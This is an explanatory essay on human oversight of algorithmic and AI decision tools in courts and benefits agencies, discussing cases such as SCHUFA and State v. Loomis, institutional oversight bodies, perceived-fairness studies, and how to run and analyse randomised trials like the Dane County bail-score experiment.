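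The German court that referred the case saw that if SCHUFA was not treated as having made the decision, nobody would be left to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the scoring worked.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes such reliance as giving the score a "determining role". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether an exception still allowed the scoring.

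The same reasoning could apply to a public agency. Suppose a contractor scores benefit claims and officials refuse 97 of every 100 claimants with a low score. A claimant could argue that the score decided the claim, even though an official signed every letter. The agency might reply that its officials read each file and agreed because the tool was right. A high agreement rate is consistent with both accounts, so the agency would need records of what its officials examined. Without those records, an agency with an accurate tool is especially open to this argument, because careful officials would rarely have reason to disagree with the tool.

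In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The amended text in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) shows that the same test has applied in full to law enforcement since 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, sees the new law as replacing a ban that had exceptions with a right to challenge decisions.

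The term "meaningful involvement" does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently. A reviewer who has time to examine only eight of her 100 cases properly would find it hard to claim meaningful involvement in the rest.

### Loomis and its warnings to judges

The United States has no general rule of this kind. The best-known US ruling on the issue is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge mentioned COMPAS scores from a report that rated Loomis as high-risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

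Loomis argued that he could not test the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check the information used to calculate them, which came from public records and his own answers. It upheld the sentence because the judge had given other reasons for it and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

But the court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must explain what else supports the sentence. A report that contains COMPAS scores must also warn the judge about several weaknesses:

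- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the facts.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies suggest that it may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often.
- Its developers built it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

These warnings seem hard for a judge to use. If she learns that the score may be too high for minority defendants, she still doesn't know by how much, so she can only guess at a correction or ignore the warning. The limits on the score are also less strict than they seem. A judge may still use it to consider whether a person can safely serve a sentence in the community, and someone who can't will usually go to prison.

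The point about facts was stronger, because a defendant who finds another person's conviction in his record can have it removed. But Loomis couldn't work out how much any fact had added to his score, or therefore whether correcting it would have changed anything.

### Should the judge oversee the tool alone?

Both the AI Act and *Loomis* rely heavily on the person who receives the output. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as active involvement by at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A judge can evaluate the output in a case before her, but she sees too few cases to monitor the system.

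In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) examines the responsibilities, skills, motives and biases that judges bring to overseeing AI. She concludes that overseeing high-risk tools is too big a task for judges in individual cases to handle alone, and proposes involving them differently. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, argues for dedicated oversight bodies because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. These bodies would work on the tools' design and review their results.

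Consistency is another reason to involve an institution. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, a research project description, warns that judges may oversee the same tool in different ways and lose the consistency the court bought it for. If one judge follows every recommendation and another ignores them all, the outcome of a case still depends on which judge hears it.

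The objection to an oversight body is that a judge must be independent of anyone who might want to influence her rulings, including her own court's managers. If the body asks a judge why she overrides 30% of recommendations when her colleagues override 12%, she may start following recommendations to avoid being asked again, and the defendant in front of her will never know. The danger is greater if a ministry of justice appoints the body, because the government is a party to many of the cases. The judge also has a personal duty to decide the case, since the body did not hear the witnesses and cannot give the reasons for her ruling.

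These arguments count against supervising judges, but much of the oversight that Banks and the Tilburg paper describe concerns the tool. An oversight body can measure error rates across 3,000 bail cases, refuse a new version of the software or switch it off without taking a view on any pending case. It can send each judge her own override figures privately and keep only the totals. Article 74 of the AI Act makes a similar distinction by forbidding regulators to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

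When a court changes a release matrix so that a score of 5 leads to weekly reporting instead of text reminders, it changes the advice in hundreds of cases without deciding any of them. That is a policy choice, and the court should make it in public, with judges involved and free to depart from the matrix.

### Oversight that protects the tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that oversight rules protect people at all. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, a rule that relies on a reviewer who can't catch errors also makes a flawed tool look safe, so an agency adopts one it would otherwise have rejected, and the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. *Loomis* fits this description fairly well, since the court listed serious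 doubts about COMPAS and then let judges keep using it.

He proposes two steps before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency must first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public must then have a chance to review the case for it, and a democratic body must approve it.

One reply is that Green compares imperfect oversight with good oversight, when the alternative is often an official deciding without a tool. An asylum applicant whose chances depend heavily on which judge hears the case might gain from a tool even if human review of its output is mediocre. People also sometimes catch errors, as the child welfare staff did. Agencies may need to use a tool before they can learn how people respond to it.

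The default judgment experiment tested reviewers on closed files without putting anyone's wages at risk, and a court could do the same before buying a tool. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, even if his general pessimism goes too far. His demand for democratic approval is harder to apply to courts, because a legislature that chose the software judges use could influence their rulings. The judiciary could consult the public instead. This would be a weaker substitute, but it would let defence lawyers and others who know the tool's effects criticise it.

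In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the system and its designers by absorbing the blame. She drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where investigators and the press focused on operators who had only limited control over what happened.

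A judge who gets 100 recommendations in a morning could end up in the same position. If one of the people she releases commits a murder, the newspapers will print her name, but probably not the names of the administrator who set the length of the list or the developer who set the weights.

Judges have more control than most operators, though. They can adjourn a case or refuse to follow the tool, and they have accepted a public duty to answer for what they sign. Judges Neals and Wingate did not type the prompts that led to their faulty orders, but they ran the chambers in which staff filed unreviewed drafts, so it was fair to hold them responsible. Elish's point has more force when someone else set the judge's time limit and the judge could not realistically refuse to follow the tool.

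Several people can also be responsible at once. The next table lists each duty under whoever has the power to carry it out. The duties to design for oversight, monitor, suspend and give notice come from the AI Act, and the rest are suggestions.

| Who | What they control | What they should do | When they should answer for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Design, training data and updates | Design the tool so that people can check it, publish error rates and known weaknesses, and give warning before changing the model | They knew of the defect or should have found it |
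| Court administration | Purchasing, training, lists and logs | Test the tool first, allow enough time for review, monitor results, suspend a faulty tool and notify parties | The judge had no realistic chance of catching the error |
| Judge | The decision in the case | Examine the output and the file, hear objections, and give reasons of her own | She had the time and means to catch the error and did not look |
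| Appeal court | Standards of review and remedies | Order disclosure, test whether the reasons stand without the tool, and report recurring faults to the administration | It leaves a fault in place after a party has proved it |

A vendor and a judge answer for a decision in different ways. The vendor may owe the court money under its contract. In many countries nobody can sue a judge for damages over a ruling. She is instead held to account by having to give reasons, by reversal on appeal and, in serious cases, by discipline. Appeal is therefore especially important for the person who lost.

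### Why perceived fairness is poor evidence of real review

A court might hope to use public opinion to judge whether its oversight is adequate. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) found that people regard machine judges as less fair than human ones. They argue that this matters because people obey the law partly out of a belief that its procedures are just.

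*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a person closes that gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

Adding the human eliminated the gap even when that person checked very little. The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. ACLE (2025), an Amsterdam research centre, summarised an earlier version of the study, which compared a thorough review with a brief one. In that version, the gap persisted among Black participants but was smaller than among white participants to begin with. The summaries do not establish why the groups differed. Some participants may have doubted that a human judge would protect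 them, but that is a guess.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 264 people and also concludes that combining a human with AI may preserve trust while full automation undermines it.

If people find a brief review as fair as a thorough one, their opinion can't reveal which kind a court provides. The reasoning is the same as for any test:

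Odds of real review after the survey = odds before it × (chance of this result if review is real / chance of this result if review is token)

If a survey result is equally likely whether a court reviews decisions properly or signs them without reading, the fraction is 1 and the result doesn't help tell which the court is doing. For example, suppose half of a country's courts review properly, half sign without reading, and 70% of people approve of the courts in each group. A court with 70% approval still has a 50% chance of being one that signs without reading.

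Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" to describe a nominal reviewer making a flawed process look legitimate. Green raises the same objection, and the experiments support half of it. They show that token review can win public acceptance, but not how often courts provide only token review. The participants rated decisions about other people, and a defendant whose own hearing lasts two minutes may be less willing to accept the process.

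Giving reasons has a similar effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024) found in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* that reasons that were specific enough to the individual case improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human decisions, closing much of the gap between them. An agency could therefore raise its approval ratings by having an LLM write individual reasons, without correcting any errors.

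### What a party needs to contest a decision

A person who wants to challenge a decision first needs to know that a tool played a part in it. If possible, they should be told before the ruling, when a mistake is easy to correct and they still have the right to complain, which the ex-husband in the dog case had lost.

He also needs the tool's output as the judge saw it. A recommendation to detain can have a different effect from a score of 5, as Kentucky showed, so a summary such as "the court considered a risk assessment" is too vague.

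The inputs are usually the easiest part to challenge, because a defendant knows whether a conviction is his and a claimant knows her own income. If the tool searched for similar cases, the inputs include the facts it used to match them.

Finally, the decision needs reasons that support it without the tool's output. An appeal court can cross out every reference to the output and ask whether the rest still supports the result. This test can expose a decision that has no other support, but it can't prove that the tool had no influence. A judge can write sound reasons for a decision that the score led her to, and she may not know that it did. The written reasons in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment were incomplete in a similar way.

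European law requires some of the items on this list. Article 26 of the AI Act requires notice, and Article 86 entitles people significantly affected by a high-risk decision to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Where the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### One challenge to a bail score

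Suppose the judge in the case of the 22-year-old accused of stealing a car does not follow the protocol. She sees his scores, 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest, and orders weekly reporting, which the county recommends for those scores. Her only reason is that "the assessment supports this condition". Weekly reporting would make the man miss shifts at work.

His lawyer asks for the score sheet and the facts behind it. The sheet lists one misdemeanour conviction, and the court record shows that it belongs to the man's brother. Because the points table is public, the lawyer can recalculate the scores himself:

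| | With the brother's conviction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Points for missing court | 4 | 3 |
| Score for missing court | 4 | 4 |
| Points for a new arrest | 7 | 6 |
| Score for a new arrest | 5 | 4 |

If the county recommends text reminders for two scores of 4, the correction changes the advice. The judge gave no other reason for weekly reporting, so she should reconsider her order. If she had relied only on the score for missing court, the mistake would not have mattered, because that score stays at 4.

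The judge might answer that she would have ordered weekly reporting anyway because the man missed a hearing last year. The dispute is then about ordinary evidence, and his lawyer can produce the hospital's discharge letter. If she refuses to change the order, an appeal court can read the letter and consider whether the missed hearing justifies weekly reporting. The appeal court should usually send the case back rather than set conditions itself, because the judge can question the man and the appeal court probably can't.

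The lawyer would need outcomes from many cases to argue that the PSA gives too many points for being under 23, and only the court administration is likely to have them. The appeal court could order it to disclose its latest accuracy figures by age. If they showed a fault, every young defendant in the county would benefit from the challenge.

With COMPAS, the lawyer could have found the incorrectly recorded conviction but would have needed the vendor or the probation office to recalculate the score. An LLM may produce different text each time it drafts a ruling, so running it again proves little. A party does better to challenge the signed ruling by looking up its citations and checking whether it answers the arguments they made.

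### Secret deliberations and trade secrets

Judges do not normally disclose their notes, early drafts or what their clerks told them. Secrecy lets a judge try out a view and abandon it, and it stops the losing party from treating each change of mind as a ground of appeal. A judge who knew that both sides would read the questions she asked an LLM might stop using it to find weak points in the stronger side's case, which is one of its more useful functions.

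But a risk score is more like a probation officer's report than a judge's notes. It gives the judge outside information about the defendant, who should be able to respond to it. A court could therefore disclose whatever the tool supplied about the parties or the evidence, including scores, flags, matched cases and lists of facts, and keep the judge's own prompts, edits and provisional decisions private.

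An LLM's recommendation on who should win falls between a clerk's memo and a score. It resembles the memo, which would stay secret, but it may influence the judge as much as a score does, and hundreds of judges may be using the same model. If a court permits such recommendations, the parties have a strong claim to see them before the ruling. Where disclosure would reveal the judge's thinking, the court could seal the record and let the appeal court open it if a party shows good reason to believe that the judge simply adopted the output.

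A vendor's trade secrets deserve less protection than a court's deliberations, because they serve the vendor's business rather than the fairness of the trial. Vendors still have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published formula. The AI Act also protects trade secrets when companies share information about a system's components, according to the clause in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

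The CJEU addressed this conflict in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, another credit-scoring case. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The CJEU also suggested that the person may not need the formula, since it could be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result.

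For the man on bail, such an explanation might read: "Without the misdemeanour conviction, your score for a new arrest would have been 4 instead of 5." A defendant in Loomis's position could then learn whether a disputed fact affected the score, and the developer would not have to reveal its software to competitors. An independent expert bound by confidentiality would still need access to the software, because the explanation would not let the defendant find a badly chosen weight.

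A court can avoid much of the dispute by requiring both kinds of access in the contract when it buys a tool. If the vendor refuses, the court can use an alternative such as the PSA, whose points table is public. The court has much less power to insist once it has used a secret tool in thousands of cases.

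## Testing whether people decide better with the tool

A contract can give a court access to a tool's weights and error rates, but neither shows whether judges decide better with the tool. A tool can be accurate without giving a judge any useful information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. That model would give a judge the same answer for everyone.

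A tool that distinguishes well between people may still not improve decisions. Suppose a judge and a tool each get 800 of 1,000 cases right, an accuracy of 80%. If they get the same 200 cases wrong, the tool can't correct any of the judge's errors, but with the same accuracy and errors in different cases, each could correct the other.

A court therefore needs to compare three systems: the judge alone, the judge with the tool's advice, and the tool alone. Comparing the first two shows whether the tool is worth having, and comparing the last two shows what the court gains or loses by keeping a person in charge. Few courts could lawfully let a tool decide real cases as an experiment, but they can record what it would have recommended.

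### Why ordinary court records can't answer the question

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge at a first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go home on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Court records show how many people committed new offences after a signature bond, but not how many of those given cash bail would have done so if they had been given a signature bond instead. This is known as the selective labels problem.

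This gap makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If fewer released people commit offences after a court introduces a tool, the judges may be choosing better or just releasing fewer people. Studies without random assignment, such as the one on bail overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, have to estimate the missing outcomes from differences between lenient and severe judges.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a court can avoid much of this difficulty by giving judges the tool's advice in a random selection of cases. If chance alone decides when the judge sees the advice, the cases with and without it will contain about the same share of people who would behave if released, so the court can compare the two sets of decisions without knowing what that share is.

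### Calculating the difference in errors

Take four quantities, each as a share of all the cases in a group:

- *M* is the share of people whom the judge released and who then got into trouble.
- *G* is the share whom she released and who behaved.
- *U* is the share who got cash bail but would have behaved without it (unneeded bail).
- *B* is the share who would behave if released, whatever she decided.

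The judge's errors are *M* + *U*. Nobody can observe *U*, but everyone who would behave either went free and behaved or got unneeded bail, so *B* = *G* + *U*. That gives *U* = *B* − *G*, and

Errors = *M* + *B* − *G*

Random assignment makes *B* the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. Writing 1 for the group with advice and 0 for the group without it,

Change in errors = (*M*₁ + *B* − *G*₁) − (*M*₀ + *B* − *G*₀) = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*G*₁ − *G*₀)

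The unknown *B* cancels out, and the court can count everything that remains. The table shows an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group, worked out for two possible values of *B*.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and got into trouble | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Released and behaved | 550 | 560 | +10 |
| Unneeded bail, if 700 people would behave | 150 | 140 | −10 |
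| All errors, if 700 people would behave | 350 | 320 | −30 |
| Unneeded bail, if 600 people would behave | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| All errors, if 600 people would behave | 250 | 220 | −30 |

The court knows that the advice removed 30 errors per 1,000 cases, even though it can't tell whether its unaided judges are wrong in 25% of cases or 35%.

So far, both kinds of error count equally. If the court thinks that unneeded bail is *k* times as bad as a release that ends in trouble, the formula becomes

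Change in weighted errors = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − *k*(*G*₁ − *G*₀)

The court can still calculate this for any *k*, but whether the advice helps or harms may depend on *k*. Suppose the advice makes judges stricter, so that 20 fewer people are released and get into trouble, and 15 fewer are released and stay out of trouble. With equal weights (*k* = 1), the advice removes 5 errors. If unneeded bail is twice as bad as a bad release (*k* = 2), the advice does net harm equal to 10 bad releases (−20 + 30). The harm and benefit are equal when *k* is about 1.3. A court should choose *k* before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick a weight that favours the tool.

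The method depends on two conditions besides random assignment. First, the advice must affect what defendants do only through the judge's decision. If she tells a defendant that the computer rates him as dangerous, he may behave better out of fear, and researchers would wrongly credit the tool with improving her choices. Second, advice in one case must not affect her decisions in other cases. A judge who sees scores in half her cases may learn to guess them in the rest, which would make her decisions in the two groups more alike and hide some of the tool's effect.

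### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Dane County trial worked. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, court staff calculated PSA scores for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the criminal history behind them; otherwise the judge received none of this. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk who issued the numbers knew which came next.

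The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes told her about the defendant's job and family or about his criminal history. To limit the influence of earlier cases, the researchers analysed only each person's first hearing during the trial, which left 1,891 cases. This table uses counts from the preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

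| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about three-quarters of the cases where she saw its score and in 70% of the cases where she didn't, because her decisions and the tool's recommendations often depended on the same facts. The advice accounts for only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement. A court that looked only at the cases with scores might attribute all of the agreement to the tool.

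The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed either, but there was a small shift in who received it. The judge became more likely to impose cash bail when the tool recommended it and less likely when the tool recommended a signature bond, although that drop is small enough to be due to chance. If the recommendations were better than the judge's own choices, this shift should have reduced her errors.

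#### No detectable gain in accuracy

The published analysis focuses on new criminal activity. It found no significant change in the judge's error rate, in releases that ended in a new offence, or in unnecessary bail. The same was true when the researchers looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. The judge also did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override.

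Earlier counts from Imai and colleagues illustrate the formula and how much uncertainty remains. Without the score, the judge released 705 people, of whom 211 were involved in new criminal activity and 494 were not. With the score, she also released 705 people, of whom 202 were involved in new criminal activity and 503 were not. As shares of all cases in each group, *M* fell from 22.4% to 21.3% and *G* rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Errors therefore fell by about 1.7 percentage points.

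The margin of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points either way. The published analysis uses updated outcomes and adjusts for defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin somewhat. If the score had only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, and every such move had corrected an error, her error rate would have fallen by about 5.6 points. Even that improvement could have gone undetected in the simple calculation. The trial is therefore good evidence that this score changed few decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether those few changes were for the better.

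#### The tool alone

The tool did not decide bail for any defendant in the trial, so the researchers could only put limits on how well it would have done. In the group without scores, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of them she ordered a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail, and the researchers could see how those defendants behaved. In the other 89 she ordered cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. The limits cover every possibility, from all 89 behaving well to none.

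That can be enough to settle a question. If 120 of the 195 people behaved, the tool would have ordered unneeded bail for all 120. Even if every one of the 89 would have behaved, the judge would have ordered only 89 unneeded bails in these cases, which is 31 fewer than the tool. (The 120 is invented.)

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have led to substantially more unneeded bail than leaving the decision to the judge alone, with no significant difference in releases that ended in a new offence. The judge alone was clearly better if unneeded bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release, and the tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. When both errors counted equally, the overall comparison was inconclusive, although the tool did significantly worse than the judge for non-white defendants.

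Some of this may come from the county's policy and not from the scores. The release matrix recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the unaided judge ordered it in 25%, so the tool had more chances to recommend unnecessary bail. In the mid-Atlantic study, where the algorithm beat most judges, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Dane County could make its matrix more lenient without changing the PSA weights, and the tool alone might then do better.

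The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open LLM, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. Its choices, too, were harsher than the judge's and would have led to more unneeded cash bail. But Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had neither the officer's account nor anything said in court. A current model with the whole file might do better or worse.

They then searched for a rule about when to show the judge a score. The best rule showed it only when the scores for missing court and new criminal activity were fairly high and the tool had also flagged a risk of violence. This rule would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score. The gain is small, and a court should test such a rule on new cases before adopting it.

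#### How far the results go

The analysis uses interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The paper refers to "the same human judge" deciding with and without the recommendation, so the results may largely reflect one person's habits. A judge with less experience or weaker views might respond differently. The PSA is also a simple points table, and a judge who already considers age and criminal record may learn little from it.

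The definition of an error is also debatable. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if the bail didn't prevent the offence. In the earlier data, 110 of the 481 people who received cash bail (23%) were involved in new criminal activity anyway, presumably in some cases after paying and being released. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that whether a decision is right may depend on what would happen under both options, but taking both into account requires stronger assumptions.

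### The Colorado benefits trial

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a text tool with adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims, in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggests topics and drafts the questions, and the adjudicator edits them. The researchers trained a small open model, LLaMA-3 8B, on the work of experienced adjudicators and ran it on the agency's own secure system to protect claimants' data.

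Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 closed claims from people who had quit their jobs. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator alternated weekly between using the tool and working without it. One left partway through after a promotion, so the trial produced 788 sets of questions instead of 800.

Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the agency had sent when it first handled the claim, or unedited questions from the tool.

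The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. Adjudicators said it helped them handle easy claims quickly, but in complex ones the time they spent editing cancelled out the time saved on drafting. With the tool they asked slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. They decided to send questions in 87% of claims with or without it, so having a draft ready didn't lead them to contact people unnecessarily.

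| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone against the questions originally sent | 90 | 54% preferred the tool, 31% the original |
| Unaided adjudicator in the trial against the questions originally sent | 105 | 56% preferred the adjudicator, 26% the original |
| Adjudicator with the tool against adjudicator without it | 750 | No significant difference |
| Adjudicator with the tool against the tool alone | 202 | Strong preference for the adjudicator with the tool |

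### Comparisons that mislead

A vendor could truthfully advertise the top row of that table, but the adjudicators in the trial beat the agency's old questions by at least as much without any AI. They may have been better than average, since the agency chose them. They also had no backlog of waiting claims and knew that somebody would check their work. Any of these could explain the improvement over the old questions, and we can tell that the AI wasn't needed for it only because one group worked without the tool. With only 90 pairs, the result for the tool alone also fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.1).

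Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether they decide better with a tool. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, but only half thought it saved them time. An agency that relied on their ratings would have bought a tool that showed no average gain in the randomised comparison.

The bottom row can mislead in the opposite direction. It shows that people improve the tool's drafts, which is a good reason not to send them unedited, but they might have written equally good questions without the tool. Adjudicators left only 22% of the drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that adjudicators relied on the tool neither too much nor too little. The editing shows that they read the drafts, but not how many serious mistakes they would have caught.

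The evidence that the tool reduced variation between adjudicators is promising but limited. Two adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote without it. Their work was weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This would fit a tool that helps weaker staff most. But the researchers grouped these two together based on answers they gave after using the tool, and two people are too few to show that it would work for others.

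The trial also doesn't settle whether the tool would help during a surge in claims, when an agency hires inexperienced staff and everyone is short of time. Magesh and colleagues think it probably would, since the tool alone did about as well as, or better than, the agency's past work. Their guess is reasonable, and an agency could test it by repeating the trial with new recruits and a time limit. The trial didn't measure whether better questions lead to more accurate benefits decisions, either.

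### A trial plan for a court

A court should start by testing on closed files, as the researchers did in Colorado and in the default judgment experiment. A live trial should follow, because closed files leave out the hearing and the pressure of a full caseload.

#### What to assign at random

The simplest way to test a risk score is to assign it case by case. Each judge then decides some cases with the score and some without it, so differences between judges don't distort the comparison. Staff should calculate the score in every case, as they did in Dane County. Otherwise, the court won't know how often judges agree with the tool without seeing its score. The software should assign the cases, and nobody should be able to change the assignments.

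Assigning the tool case by case works less well if the tool changes how people work in general. A judge who has learned from an LLM to structure her rulings differently can't unlearn it for the next case. The court can alternate weeks with and without the tool, as Colorado did, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It can also give the tool to only some judges, but then it needs many more judges, because one unusually severe judge could skew the result.

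The court should count each case in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the judge never opened the score. She may have opened it only in the cases she found hardest, and comparing just those with all the cases in the other group would then make the tool look worse than it is.

#### What to measure

For bail, the court can use the formula above, with a weight it has published in advance. For written rulings, a panel should decide a sample of files without seeing the tool's output or the judge's ruling. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because the panel can give an answer for every file.

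A noise audit of the closed files can show whether judges have become more consistent, which live cases can't show because only one judge decides each of them. If four judges decide every file, two with the tool and two without, the court can compare how much the judges within each pair disagree. It should report this next to the error rate.

The court should also calculate the change in errors for each group of defendants. The same formula works, but the groups can quickly become small. The Dane County data included 154 non-white women, which gives a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points either way. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With four groups and three outcomes, a tool that has no effect would still give at least one significant result about 46% of the time, if the tests were independent. In the earlier Dane County analysis, Imai and colleagues found signs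 that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but they presented these findings as only suggestive. A court should name the few groups it cares about most before the trial starts and treat any other finding as a question to test in the next trial.

#### How many cases

Give each case a value of 1 if the judge released the person and he got into trouble, −1 if she released him and he behaved, and 0 if she ordered cash bail. The difference between the two groups' average values is the change in errors. If *v* is the variance of these values and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting, the court needs about

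Cases in each group = 15.7 × *v* / *d*²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual 5% significance level. In the earlier Dane County data, *v* was about 0.65. To detect a change of 5 percentage points, a similar court would need

15.7 × 0.65 / 0.05² ≈ 4,100 cases in each group

That is 8,200 cases in all. Detecting a change of 3 points would take about 11,300 cases in each group. With about 945 in each, the Dane County analysis could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more, unless its statistical adjustments helped a great deal.

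Recording a provisional decision, as in the bail protocol, can reduce the number of cases the court needs. The judge records what she intends to do before the software reveals or withholds the score. When she already agrees with the tool, the score will rarely change her mind, so nearly all of its effect must come from the cases in which she disagrees with it. If she disagrees in 30% of cases, an overall change of 3 points means a change of 10 points among those cases. Assuming a similar *v*, the court then needs about 1,000 such cases in each group. To find them, it would have to hear about 3,400 cases per group instead of 11,300.

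If the court assigns each judge to work either with or without the tool, instead of assigning case by case, it needs more cases. When each judge decides 200 cases and differences between judges account for 1% of the variation in the values, it needs about three times as many.

#### The ethics of withholding or giving advice

A defendant with an odd case number might object that he was denied a score that could have helped him, and one with an even number that he was subjected to a score nobody had shown to be useful. Both have a point, but the court is running the trial because it doesn't yet know which of them is better off. Chance also already decides which judge many defendants get, which can matter far more than a score. Harvard's ethics board approved the Dane County experiment, whose subjects faced a real loss of liberty, and a court should get similar outside approval.

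The argument fails if good evidence already shows that the tool helps or harms. It also doesn't justify a court withholding a score that judges must consider by law, as in Kentucky. Such a court could instead compare two ways of displaying the score.

A harder problem is that the method works best if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, but fairness requires that they can challenge anything the judge relied on. The court can tell everyone that it is testing the tool, and give both lawyers the score whenever the judge receives it. After the decision, it can give the score sheet to every defendant, including those whose judge didn't see it. Any effect of knowing the score on how people behave on release should then be similar in both groups.

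An outside committee should look at the results partway through and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. The court should also set a date for publishing the full results. Dane County's trial stopped assigning cases at the end of 2019, but the analysis published in September 2025 still used interim data. Until it has its results, the court should sign only a short contract so that it can still drop the tool.

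## Monitoring the oversight once the tool is in use

A trial of an AI tool measures how people use it in its first months, when they know researchers are watching. Two years later, the vendor may have replaced the model, the mix of cases may have changed, and judges may have stopped opening the case files. A court therefore has to keep measuring how people use the tool, with methods cheap enough to repeat every few months.

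### What to record in each case

The software should make a record while the judge works, because nobody can reliably reconstruct later what she saw and when. For the man accused of stealing a car, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | PSA points table, county matrix of 1 March | Links a run of errors to a change in the tool |
| Inputs | The nine facts and the record behind each | Exposes a conviction that belongs to his brother |
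| Output as displayed | Scores of 4 and 5, weekly reporting | Lets an appeal court see what the judge saw |
| Times | File opened 10:02, scores displayed 10:11, order signed 10:14 | Shows whether she had time to read the file |
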